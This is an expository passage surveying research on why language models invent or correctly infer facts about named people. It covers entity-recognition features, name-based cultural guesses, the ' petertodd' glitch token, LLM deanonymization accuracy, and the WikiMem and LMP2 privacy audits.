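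A chatbot can decline selectively only if its internal numbers contain a signal that separates names it has facts about from other names. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a signal with *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite the list of numbers at a token's position as a sum of a few patterns, or *features*, from a large dictionary.

The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for features that were active at the end of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. Some features showed this pattern for all four types of item. In the smaller Gemma model, one was active for "Michael Jordan" and another for the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

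The researchers then changed these features while the chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown items:

- When they amplified the "unknown" feature, the model declined almost every time.
- When they removed that feature's direction from the weights, it declined much less often than before.
- When they amplified the "known" feature, refusals fell only slightly. But the model did invent an answer about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, for whom it had previously declined.

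The "unknown" feature also reduced later layers' attention to the name, which disrupted the step where a model extracts a person's attributes. The effects on refusal were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how such features interact in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model continued the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it supplied pickleball. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. "Can't answer" features seemed to be active by default whenever a user asked something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

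Activating the known-answer features for Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes led to answers like "Hypothetical". However, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The changes also had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

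The mechanism can also fail without intervention. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The known-name features were weakly active, and the model declined to answer once the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, the known-answer features were inactive and the model declined without intervention.

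Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the failure more broadly. The model recognises a name but has no other facts about the person, and the familiar name still switches off its default of declining to answer. This could explain why a model invents a life story for a private individual instead of answering "I don't know". The Karpathy example doesn't quite demonstrate this, because the model connected him with deep learning and lacked only the title of a paper. Neither team traced an invented biography of a private individual.

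If this happens to private people, it falls between the two views. The name would be familiar from the training text, but nothing in that text would have connected it with the crime. Removing the name from the training text might then restore the refusal, even though there was no false statement to remove.

### What a name suggests on its own

A model that has to guess about a person can still use the person's name. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, measured how much models assume from a first name. They took 30 common first names from each of 30 countries, half male and half female. They gave a model one of these as the user's name, then asked for suggestions about food, clothing, rituals and traditions. Another model judged whether each answer leaned towards a particular country's culture, and its judgements were 95% accurate on a sample that people had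 also labelled. They then subtracted the rate at which the same questions produced such answers without a name.

The results varied widely between countries. In Meta's Llama, Korean and Russian names raised the share of answers that leaned towards those countries by roughly 40 to 50 percentage points. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names slightly lowered the share for their own countries in some models. Averaged over countries and four models, the share for clothing was 7.1% without a name and 12.1% with one.

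For names shared by several countries, the answers tended to favour one or two of them. "Juan" scored 13.9% for Mexico, 11.3% for the United States and 6.2% for Spain, while "Mark" scored 10.1% for the United States and 1.0% for Canada. A Spanish Juan or a Canadian Mark would often get suggestions meant for people from another country.

These numbers come from suggestions to a user, not statements about a third person, so they are indirect evidence about false biographies. Pawar and colleagues also left out surnames to protect privacy. A surname like Holmen probably influences a model's guess about origin a good deal, but their study didn't test this.

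For gender and race, they cite earlier work such as Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024), which found that models in American scenarios systematically disadvantaged names common among women and racial minorities, with the worst results for names associated with Black women. A model can therefore apply a prejudice to someone purely because of their name, without any training text about them.

### Holmen's invented crime and his real sons

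The view that the model invents traits explains the murder story better than a learned association does. ChatGPT's varying answers about Holmen and his brother resemble the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, although OpenAI had changed ChatGPT before it gave the answer about a songwriter. The view explains Bernklau's case less well, because random guesses would be unlikely to keep matching the crimes of defendants he had reported on.

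The bound predicts that the model will give wrong answers, but it doesn't predict that they will be about murder. If the model had guessed in proportion to the jobs people have, it would have called Holmen a teacher or an electrician. But a calibrated model follows the proportions in text, and much of the text that gives a private person's full name is news about accidents, trials and deaths, which could easily bias a guess towards crime.

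The true details are harder to explain. Kalai and Vempala's original bound treats all statements missing from the training text as equally likely to be true, and assumes that false ones vastly outnumber true ones, which leaves almost no room for a lucky guess. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, drop this assumption for a group of plausible statements that the training text supports without settling. If a model's guesses within this group are true with probability $\gamma$, it should produce

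$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

true guesses for every false one, or one for every nine if $\gamma = 0.1$. They developed this for scientific discovery, but it fits Holmen's home town well, since Trondheim is a plausible guess for a Norwegian name. Name cues can't explain the three sons, though, because nothing in "Arve Hjalmar Holmen" indicates how many children he has.

Chance could still account for the rest. Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that the model places one in ten unknown Norwegians in Trondheim, that one father in 30 has three sons and no daughters, and that one story in five gets the age gap about right. All three details would then match in one story out of 1,500. That seems unlikely for any particular person, but Holmen is not a random user. He is one of the few who complained, out of an unknown number who received false stories, and the matches are part of what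 made his case striking. A correct employer or wife's name would have been just as striking. If ChatGPT invented such stories for several thousand fathers, we should expect a case like his. A full match would be much less likely if the boys' exact ages were right, as heise online reported. If only one story in 100 got both ages right, all the details would match in one story out of 30,000.

The model could also have memorised the family details. A birth notice or a sports club's website might mention Holmen, his town and his sons, and someone searching for a murder case could easily miss it. Or the details could have come from the conversation, since Holmen had made several other queries that day.

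The conversation is the easiest to check, because Holmen can reread what he typed if he still has the history. Someone with access to the same version of the model could test chance and name cues by asking it about Holmen and other Norwegian names, then counting how often its answers mention Trondheim and three sons. Only a much higher count for Holmen would suggest that the model had memorised those details. Training text is the hardest to check, because only OpenAI can search what it used. If an outsider found a web page about Holmen's family, that would show that the model could have learned the details there, but not that it did.

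## Usernames that acquired a character: the case of " petertodd"

Outsiders couldn't compare Holmen's name with others by putting a few thousand questions to the version of ChatGPT he used. Matthew Watkins did something similar with a username and GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. In *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (Watkins, 2023), he reported that " petertodd" often led GPT-3 to write about tyrants, demons and supervillains. The string matches the handle of Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer whom none of these descriptions fit. Watkins stressed that he was writing about the string, not about anyone of that name. Todd reacted briefly and calmly on Twitter.

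### How a username becomes a single token

A model normally receives a rare name in several pieces, but GPT-3 received " petertodd" as one. GPT-3 used the vocabulary that OpenAI had built for GPT-2 with a procedure called byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single bytes (roughly, characters), finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a body of text, and joins them into a new vocabulary entry. It then counts again and repeats the process until the vocabulary is full, which for GPT-2 meant 50,257 entries. Longer entries are built from shorter ones, so "ertodd" entered the vocabulary before " petertodd". Many entries, including this one, begin with the space before a word.

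A string can be common in that text for odd reasons. On the Reddit forum r/counting, members take turns posting the next whole number. *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology* traced several strange entries, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " davidjl", to the handles of the forum's most prolific posters. The user davidjl123, whose handle probably gave rise to " davidjl", had posted there 163,477 times, according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (2023).

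Each token in a model's vocabulary has an *embedding*, a list of numbers that the model looks up whenever the token appears. An embedding starts out random, and the model learns what the token means mainly from text that contains it. If developers build the vocabulary on one body of text and train the model on another, a string that was common in the first may hardly occur in the second. Its token stays in the vocabulary, but the embedding gets little or no useful training. Researchers call such a token a *glitch token* when the model handles it erratically.

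*A New Class of Glitch Tokens* searched OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text, and found " petertodd" 29 times, " volunteers" 20,284 times and " SolidGoldMagikarp" zero times. GPT-3 learned from a larger and different collection, so these counts are only a rough guide, but they suggest that " petertodd" was undertrained rather than untrained.

Most glitch tokens don't acquire a character. Willison noted that when users told GPT-4 to repeat " davidjl", it treated the string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Martin Fell, who has experimented with these tokens, recalled that " davidjl" was the only older glitch token to survive in the larger vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He blamed the same mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model.

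### What GPT-3 wrote about " petertodd"

Watkins mainly used three versions of GPT-3. The base version, davinci, continued whatever text it received. OpenAI had trained davinci-instruct-beta to follow instructions, and text-davinci-003 to follow instructions and be a friendly assistant. For most prompts he collected 250 answers at a *temperature* of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the model should always choose the most probable one.

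When he asked davinci-instruct-beta "So what's the deal with " petertodd"?", it often answered as if he had asked about another word, most often "tyrant", "antagonist", "entitlement" or "neoliberalism". Plain requests for a poem about the string mostly produced bleak verse about rage, death and decay, and far fewer cheerful poems.

He then asked the same model which character from a given work was most closely related to " petertodd". For the Bible, 45% of the 250 answers were Satan (75) or the Devil, Lucifer or the Antichrist (37 together). For the television series *Doctor Who*, 151 answers named the hero's arch-enemy, the Master, but 55 named the Doctor himself. For Harry Potter, the second most common answer, after the villain Voldemort, was the kindly headmaster Dumbledore. The friendlier text-davinci-003 tended to name figures such as the biblical priest Melchizedek and the *Star Wars*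 robot C-3PO.

That model had a different peculiarity. Watkins gave it a request for a poem about " petertodd" and the start of a reply, "Sure, here is a poem about", and let it finish 2,000 times. The model usually changed the subject:

| Name in the poem | Poems | Share of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| " Leilan" | 1,042 | 52.1% |
| " Pyrrha" | 488 | 24.4% |
| " Skydragon" | 485 | 24.3% |
| " Tsukuyomi" | 168 | 8.4% |
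| " petertodd" | 12 | 0.6% |

Watkins gave the last share as 6%, which is ten times too high. The shares add up to more than 100% because some poems contain several names. Leilan, Skydragon and Tsukuyomi are characters in *Puzzle & Dragons*, a Japanese mobile game. Pyrrha probably comes from the animated series *RWBY*.

In other prompts, text-davinci-003 connected " petertodd" with powerful AI systems. For these prompts, Watkins ran two controls. The first was " gmaxwell", another glitch token, which matches the handle of Greg Maxwell, Todd's friend and fellow Bitcoin developer. The second was "petertogg", a made-up string that looks like " petertodd". The table gives the share of answers that mentioned AI.

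| Prompt to text-davinci-003 | " petertodd" | " gmaxwell" | "petertogg" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say something reassuring about it | About 15% | None | None |
| What do you get if you cross it with language? | About 35% | 6% | About 4% |
| What if it steered human civilisation? | Almost 60% | About 4% | About 4% |

This kind of comparison would help in Holmen's case. It shows that the link with AI was specific to " petertodd", and neither the wording of the prompts nor the string's being a glitch token is enough to explain that link. But Watkins gave no such figures for "tyrant" or Satan, so other rare strings might have produced villains too.

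### Where the villain might have come from

One explanation is that tokens that get almost no training may end up with embeddings close together, and the model may then mistake one for another. This fits the poems well, because the model replaced " petertodd" with other glitch tokens. Watkins also saw the model substitute many other glitch tokens for one another.

The measurements are mixed. In GPT-J, an open model with a very similar vocabulary, " petertodd" was among the 100 entries closest to the average of all embeddings, where many glitch tokens lie. In two sizes of GPT-2 it was at a fairly ordinary distance from the average, and glitch tokens as a group turned up at all distances. The villains came from GPT-3, whose embeddings OpenAI never published, so nobody outside the company could check them. Being close to " Leilan" also doesn't explain "tyrant". The embedding might have been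 close to that of "antagonist" by chance, which would explain why the model seemed to misread " petertodd", but this is a guess.

Another possibility is that GPT-3 learned the hostility from quarrels about cryptocurrency. Todd has been involved in online controversies, and many answers about " petertodd" mentioned Bitcoin, so the model had evidently learned something about the handle's owner. Maxwell said that he and Todd had both been harassed on Reddit. He guessed that abusive posts had put their handles into the vocabulary and that someone had later removed those posts from the training text. Others disputed this. Even if he was right, his guess would better explain why the handles became glitch tokens than why " petertodd" became a villain, because the model can't have learned an insult from posts it never saw.

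The tone of the prompt also affected the answers. Watkins got the first startling one, a spelled-out "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!", after he ended a request to repeat the string with "immediately!". Some later prompts encouraged dramatic answers by introducing " petertodd" as a deity or by feeding the model strange lines from its own earlier answers. But davinci-instruct-beta's answers to the neutral request for a poem were still mostly gloomy.

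The behaviour of other models makes the quarrels a less likely source. Fell found that GPT-2 understood " petertodd" fairly well as a "crypto guy". GPT-J didn't seem to share GPT-3's associations, and the entries closest to " petertodd" in its embeddings were innocuous. Until 14 February 2023, ChatGPT stalled when asked to repeat the string and wrote almost mystical poems about it. After that date, it wrote bland verse praising the Bitcoin developer. Watkins thought the model was now probably receiving the string as " pet", "erto" and "dd", which it could connect with the names Peter and Todd.

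If ChatGPT had learned from its training text that Todd was a villain, splitting his handle into smaller tokens shouldn't have made it describe him as a respected developer. OpenAI probably switched to a new vocabulary that day, but it may also have replaced the model, which could also explain the change.

### A trait in the weights that no text put there

The case fits neither view of false traits neatly. Nobody has found a source for the answers in text that calls Todd a tyrant or an AI system, and models that processed his username normally also described him normally. Both facts count against the view that GPT-3 learned a wrong link from text about him. But the tendency was already in the weights when Watkins asked. If GPT-3 had invented a new character each time, the answers should have varied more, and " gmaxwell" should have drawn about as many references to AI.

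A model can consistently associate a particular name with a falsehood that never appeared in its training text. So even if a test finds a large difference between how a model treats a person's name and how it treats similar names, an investigator can't conclude that there is a false article to find and delete. For " petertodd", removing text about the developer might even have made the problem worse, because the model had already had too little training on that token.

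" Leilan" shows what a model can make of very little text. Watkins had text-davinci-003 complete "Leilan is the archetype of" 500 times, and 93% of the answers used the word "goddess" while 87% mentioned Mesopotamia. No traditional mythology has a goddess called Leilan, and the game's character is a fire dragon. Watkins suggested that the model had merged the character with text about Tell Leilan, an archaeological site in Syria, and the goddesses worshipped in that region. If so, the model had learned a wrong link from a few real texts, much as it might merge two people with the same name.

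Most private people are unlikely to have exactly Todd's problem, because their names are usually made up of tokens that were common in training. An undertrained token might also disturb the features that mark a name as known or unknown, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Undertrained tokens in newer models

Newer vocabularies still contain such entries, though few seem to be usernames. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) examined the embeddings of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, which uses the same vocabulary as GPT-5. About 936 of the roughly 200,000 entries had unusually small embeddings, probably because they never occurred in training. Nearly all of these were reserved slots or stray bytes. Other rare entries came from Chinese gambling, spam and adult websites. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it returned a Malayalam word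 that apparently means "people". The model seems to have learned roughly what the Abkhaz word meant without learning to reproduce it.

*From Where Words Come* (2026) found that 44% of the undertrained tokens in the code model StarCoder2 came from variable names and their parts. It attributes this to the large code repositories that dominate the text used to build the vocabulary. *MUTANT* (2025) produced far fewer undertrained tokens by building the last tenth of a vocabulary from sequences of several words instead of increasingly rare word fragments.

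Some troubling entries are common, however. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found groups of ethically concerning words in a small Qwen model and attributed them to text that occurred too often in training. Unlike glitch tokens, which appear too rarely in training, the name of a court reporter whose byline appears beside hundreds of crimes is at risk from this sort of repetition.

The best evidence on splitting comes from *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026). They cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and they tested every vocabulary entry of ten open models by asking each model to repeat the string, spell it and count its characters. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of entries failed at least one test. This definition of a glitch token is much broader than Finke's, and a model can fail to count the letters of a familiar word. Entries that failed only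 the counting test made up 15–29% of the failures.

The researchers then replaced each faulty entry with ordinary tokens that spelled the same string, without changing the weights. On average, this repaired 85% of the failures. In five models, it also raised the accuracy of answers about what the strings named from 43.7% to 69.3%. One model had described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts, but correctly described it as a library of icons once the string was split.

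This is clearer evidence than the change in ChatGPT, because the weights stayed the same. The model already had the right information, but the single token kept the model from using it. Almost a third of the answers were still wrong afterward, and the repair can't help someone whose name the tokenizer already splits into ordinary tokens.

### The wrong person behind a handle

The handle " petertodd" acquired a false character. People can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a handle with a real history to someone who never used it. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* considered more than one Peter Todd, including a Canadian academic administrator, before it settled on the developer. It had good evidence, because the developer's website, Reddit handle and GitHub handle all use the same string, but most handles come with much less evidence of who uses them.

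AI systems can now make such matches in large numbers. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) reported correctly identifying up to 68% of the people who had a true match (*recall*), with 90% of asserted matches being correct (*precision*). At that precision, 100 of every 1,000 asserted matches are false.

In one test, the system had to identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, so about one in ten of its matches was false, and it gave no answer for 86. (The published counts add up to 337, so one user is missing.) In two smaller tests on Reddit users, precision ranged from 72% to 90%, meaning that 10% to 28% of the matches were false.

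These results come from favourable conditions. The Hacker News users had all publicly linked their own LinkedIn profiles, and the researchers removed the links for the test, so every handle had a real person to find. In practice, the owner of a handle may have left no trace under a real name. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how this affects precision, which with simpler symbols is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + \pi w + (1-\pi)f}$$

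Here $\pi$ is the share of handles that have a true match among the candidates. Of those handles, the system matches a share $r$ correctly and a share $w$ to the wrong person. Of the handles without a true match, it assigns a share $f$ to someone.

With $r = 0.68$ and $w = 0.076$, precision is 90% when every handle has a match. But if only one handle in ten had a match, and the system wrongly named somebody for 5% of the others (both figures are invented), then 10,000 handles would produce 680 correct matches, 76 wrong matches among the 1,000 handles that have one, and 450 wrong matches among the 9,000 that don't. Precision would fall to about 56%, with 526 of the 1,206 asserted matches false.

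A more cautious system can avoid this by answering less often. Lermen and colleagues found that their system could keep 90% precision even when only one handle in 10,000 had a match, but recall then fell to about 9%. To choose the right level of caution, the user would need to know roughly what share of handles have a match, which is usually unknown.

A false match can do more damage than an invented story, because the posts behind it are real. If a system wrongly decides that Torvald Quennerby wrote ten years of abusive comments, anyone who checks will find the comments. Quennerby would have to prove that he is not the author, which may be impossible unless the real author comes forward. If somebody publishes the match, later models may also learn it from their training data as a fact about him.

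## Telling a learned association from a guess by asking the model

Suppose a chatbot correctly says that Torvald Quennerby speaks Norwegian. The model may have learned this from text about him, or it may have guessed it from his name. Either is also possible when the answer is false. To tell which happened, an auditor has to compare the answer with what the model produces for other names or other values, as Watkins did when he asked the same questions about " petertodd" and the made-up "petertogg".

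Two related tools, WikiMem and LMP2, make such comparisons systematically. Both are for *black-box audits*, which use only a model's outputs. (A *white-box audit* also examines the model's weights or internal activity.)

### How WikiMem scores an association

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduced WikiMem, a collection of 5,650 *probe sentences*, which are short statements with gaps for a name and a value, such as "[name]'s profession is [value]". The sentences cover 243 properties from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain. The properties include occupation, spouse, blood type and "convicted of". Staufer kept only properties that Wikidata records for at least 100 people.

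Small changes in wording can change a model's output, so each property has one plain sentence and ten paraphrases. It also has 100 *counterfactual values*, wrong values of the same type. If a model has learned that Quennerby is an optician, "optician" should fit his name better than "nurse", "carpenter" and 98 other occupations, however the sentence is worded.

The raw NLL of each sentence is a poor guide to this, because a common word like "teacher" has a low NLL after almost any name. WikiMem therefore corrects it:

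$$s(h,v) = \big[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v) - \mathrm{NLL}(h,v)\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde h}\big[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v) - \mathrm{NLL}(\tilde h,v)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the person's name, $v$ is the value, and $h_0$ is a generic subject such as "This person". Each $\tilde h$ is a scrambled version of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" or "Jane Eod" for Jane Doe, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over these versions. The first bracket measures how much better the value fits this name than it fits people in general. The second measures the same for names that only look similar. Staufer sets $\alpha = 1$, which subtracts the second bracket in full.

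With invented numbers for Quennerby, who really is an optician in this example, the calculation looks like this:

| Value | NLL, "This person" | NLL, Torvald Quennerby | NLL, scrambled names | First bracket | Score $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 9.0 | 20.5 | 22.3 | −11.5 | 1.8 |
| fisherman | 12.0 | 21.0 | 22.6 | −9.0 | 1.6 |
| optician | 14.0 | 23.5 | 27.5 | −9.5 | 4.0 |

On raw NLL, "teacher" wins, because it is a common job. After the correction for a generic subject, "fisherman" wins, perhaps because the name looks Norwegian. The scrambled names look Norwegian too, so subtracting their bracket removes that advantage and "optician" comes first. (Rare names raise the NLL of a whole sentence, but by the same amount for every value, so they don't affect the ranking.)

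With $\alpha = 1$, the generic subject drops out of the formula, because $\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

$$s(h,v) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde h}\big[\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde h,v)\big] - \mathrm{NLL}(h,v)$$

For "optician", this is 27.5 − 23.5 = 4.0. So WikiMem compares a name with scrambled versions of itself. How well the comparison removes the effect of the name's hints depends on the scrambling. For example, "Jane Eod" still suggests a woman, but "Enaj Doe" hardly does.

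When a true value ranks first, Staufer counts the association as memorised, and measures its strength by how far it leads:

$$z^* = \frac{\Delta^* - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$\Delta^*$ is the true value's lead over the best wrong one, here 4.0 − 1.8 = 2.2. $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of every candidate's lead over its strongest rival, which is negative if the candidate is behind. In the example, the two wrong candidates have leads of −2.2 and −2.4, so $\mu = -0.8$, $\sigma \approx 2.1$ and $z^* \approx 1.4$. With 101 candidates, $z^*$ can reach about 10.

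### Results for 200 people

Staufer tested 15 open models, with 410 million to 70 billion weights, on 100 people with a large web presence and 100 with a small one. Staufer measured web presence by combining the views, length and number of language editions of a person's Wikipedia article. The test covered occupation, languages, place of birth, gender and citizenship.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a true value ranked first for 38.8% of the wordings about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known people. Every model did better on the well-known group. The results for the lesser-known people were:

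| Model | Wordings with a true value first | People with none, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 4.4% | 31 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.7% | 7 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.5% | 17 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.7% | 12 |
| Qwen3 30B | 18.3% | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.4% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.5% | 23 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 6.9% | 46 |

A random ranking of 101 candidates would put a single true value first about 1% of the time. Larger models did not always recall more, but their associations tended to be stronger, with average strength rising from 2.73 in the smallest Pythia to 3.77 in the largest Llama. Staufer suspects that Mistral Small did poorly because its training data was filtered or deduplicated. It also gave only generalities when he asked it directly about five of the lesser-known people.

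The percentage of facts that count as learned depends heavily on how many wordings have to succeed. When at least one of 11 wordings had to succeed, Llama 3.1 8B had learned more than 80% of the facts about well-known people. Adding up to four true facts about the person before the probe sentence lowered the scores in every model.

The lesser-known people all had Wikidata entries, so they had more of a public record than someone like Holmen. The test also doesn't fully rule out inference from names, because a name can suggest four of the five properties. The fifth, occupation, is hard to infer from a name.

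### Adapting the test to chat services

WikiMem needs the probabilities of sentences the auditor chooses. Commercial chat services usually give probabilities only for text the model writes, and some give none. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) therefore turns the test into a fragment-completion task. Its tool, LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe), runs in a web browser and covers 50 of the 243 properties.

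A user enters a name and the true value of a property. LMP2 cuts the value to its first two characters, so "optician" becomes "op", and puts this *prefix* into up to five paraphrases, such as "Torvald Quennerby works as op". It also puts 20 random prefixes into the same paraphrases so that the model can also produce wrong values. LMP2 instructs the model to output only the corrected last word or words. One true value and five paraphrases make 5 × (1 + 20) = 105 prompts.

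LMP2 then groups identical answers and ranks them. For models that reveal probabilities, the score is

$$\mathrm{score}(v) = 0.95\,\frac{c(v)}{\max_u c(u)} + 0.05\,p(v)$$

where $c(v)$ is the number of prompts that produced the value and $p(v)$ is its average probability, after subtracting the probability that the model gives it when "Person" replaces the name. The user sees the scores of the leading values as percentages, under the heading of *association strength*. For models without probabilities, LMP2 counts each answer as a vote.

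*Confidence* is a separate measure, from 0 to 1, of how far the answers converge on one value. If four values had total strengths of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the strongest would hold 60% of the total. LMP2 reports either this share or a measure of how lopsided the distribution is, whichever is larger.

The adapted method, LMP2, no longer corrects for similar names, which is an important loss. It does subtract a baseline for a generic person, but that baseline has little influence on which value comes first, because the ranking gives 95% of its weight to how often a value appears.

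Staufer and Morehouse ran both methods on the same 100 well-known people with the same Llama model. The table gives the share of probe sentences for which a true value came first:

| Property | WikiMem | LMP2's method |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 77.6% | 64.8% |
| Place of birth | 77.0% | 41.9% |
| Languages spoken | 39.4% | 53.9% |
| Citizenship | 37.2% | 53.1% |
| Sex or gender | 5.6% | 53.9% |
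| All five | 47.4% | 53.5% |

LMP2's method scored higher than WikiMem's on the three properties that names suggest most strongly, and lower on the other two. This is what we would expect if WikiMem's correction for similar names removed hints from names and LMP2's method does not. Staufer attributed the low result for gender to safety training, which may play a part, but the prefixes could also explain it, because "fe" can hardly be completed as anything but "female".

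The two methods' results also differ on individual sentences much more than their totals suggest. WikiMem put a true value first for 2,599 of the 5,478 sentences and LMP2's method did so for 2,931, but both did so for only 1,598. Two unrelated tests with the same totals would have overlapped on about 1,390. Wording explains some of the difference. For example, the model completed "mi" correctly as a Finnish footballer's birthplace, but not when the sentence called it his "birth location".

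### Confidence is not correctness

Staufer and Morehouse next tested eight models on 100 famous people and 100 names that nobody seems to have. To make the second group, they paired common first names with surnames from other countries and used Google searches to discard any pair that resembled a real person's name.

Confidence was higher for famous people than for nonexistent ones in every model. GPT-4o's values clustered near 1 for famous people and around 0.2 to 0.3 for nonexistent ones. The gap was smallest in Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B. Ministral 8B had almost no confidence in any answer about a nonexistent person. Staufer and Morehouse attribute this to some built-in protection against inventing answers.

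This shows that the score depends on something other than the question, but not that it depends on learned facts. A Japanese first name with a Portuguese surname gives the model contradictory hints about origin, so its answers should vary more than for an ordinary name. A nonexistent person also has no true value to take a prefix from, so those names presumably got only random prefixes.

A model's high confidence is weak evidence that its answer is right. The clearest example is the property "website account on", meaning a site where the person has an account. Averaged over the eight models, confidence was about 0.57, but precision, the share of selected answers that were correct, was about 0.02. The models kept naming LinkedIn, Twitter or Instagram. On famous people's net worth, GPT-4o had a confidence of 0.85 and a precision of 0.01. Many models answered "ambidextrous" for handedness, whoever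 the person was.

A model can give the same wrong answer about a person every time without having learned anything about them. If a chatbot repeats a false claim about someone, the repetition alone is weak evidence that it has learned to link the claim to their name. The person would also need to know whether it makes the same claim about everybody.

Part of the low precision comes from strict marking. GPT-5 answered "doctorate" for someone whose recorded degree was "Doctor of Philosophy", and the answer was marked wrong. But precision was high where the models had plenty of text to learn from, such as 0.83 for GPT-4o on famous people's dates of birth. Staufer and Morehouse calculate that a random guess at a full date would be right less than once in 35,000 times. The prefix may reveal the day, which would improve the odds to roughly one in 1,150, but chance still can't explain the result.

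### What GPT-4o got right about 303 people

Staufer and Morehouse recruited 303 residents of 19 EU countries, including 105 who used AI daily, to find out what a model produces about ordinary people. Each person chose three properties, entered their own name and true values, and marked GPT-4o's answers as right or wrong. GPT-4o's top answer was right 45% of the time.

GPT-4o reached at least 60% accuracy on 11 of the 50 properties. The table lists these 11 and some of the others, with the share of participants who said the information was online.

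| Property | People who chose it | Correct | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% | 0% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Hair colour | 43 | 72% | 65% |
| Facial hair | 14 | 71% | 50% |
| Awards received | 3 | 67% | 67% |
| Languages spoken | 30 | 63% | 73% |
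| Citizenship | 28 | 62% | 62% |
| Place of education | 10 | 60% | 50% |
| Number of children | 21 | 48% | 10% |
| Religion or worldview | 32 | 42% | 18% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% | 33% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% | 58% |
| Weight | 41 | 24% | 10% |
| Academic degree | 23 | 17% | 87% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Handedness | 17 | 6% | 0% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Height | 47 | 0% | 19% |

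The count of 11 overstates how much GPT-4o knew. Three people tested awards, and eight tested how many people they had killed. The right answer for those eight was presumably zero, which the models in the earlier test gave in about 80% of cases.

Comparing GPT-4o's accuracy with what was online is more revealing. If the model had learned about these people from the web, it should have done well on occupation, which 25 of the 30 participants who chose it said was online, but it got only two right. It did much better on eye colour, which most participants had not put online. Across all properties, accuracy was 60.8% for information that people had seen or put online and 32.2% for the rest. Staufer and Morehouse take this as a sign that inference is not the whole explanation. But gender was both easy to guess and usually online, so the difference could come from the mix of properties in each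 group.

Two other comparisons suggest inference from names. Accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% for those who thought it didn't. Accuracy was slightly lower for people with rare names (45.6%) than for people with common names (50.0%), even though people with fewer namesakes should be easier to learn about.

Participants did not consider 87% of the outputs violations of their privacy, even though many were correct. Still, 72% wanted the ability to have models erase or correct personal data about them. They were asked about this after a short explanation of the EU's right to be forgotten, which may have encouraged some to say yes. In an earlier survey, 155 people were most concerned about models knowing or inventing their phone number, residence or medical condition. When people could choose what to test, fewer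 than 3% chose phone number or medical condition, and only three people chose convictions. We therefore can't estimate from this study how often GPT-4o attaches a crime to an ordinary person's name.

### Do blue eyes point to the individual?

Staufer and Morehouse found that GPT-4o's accuracy stayed fairly high for less common traits, including blue eyes and lesbian or gay orientation. A model that simply guessed the most common value each time would call everyone's eyes brown and be right only about brown-eyed people. The researchers conclude that naive guessing can't easily explain this pattern, but they call the analysis exploratory, note that some groups were tiny, and accept that name cues may have contributed.

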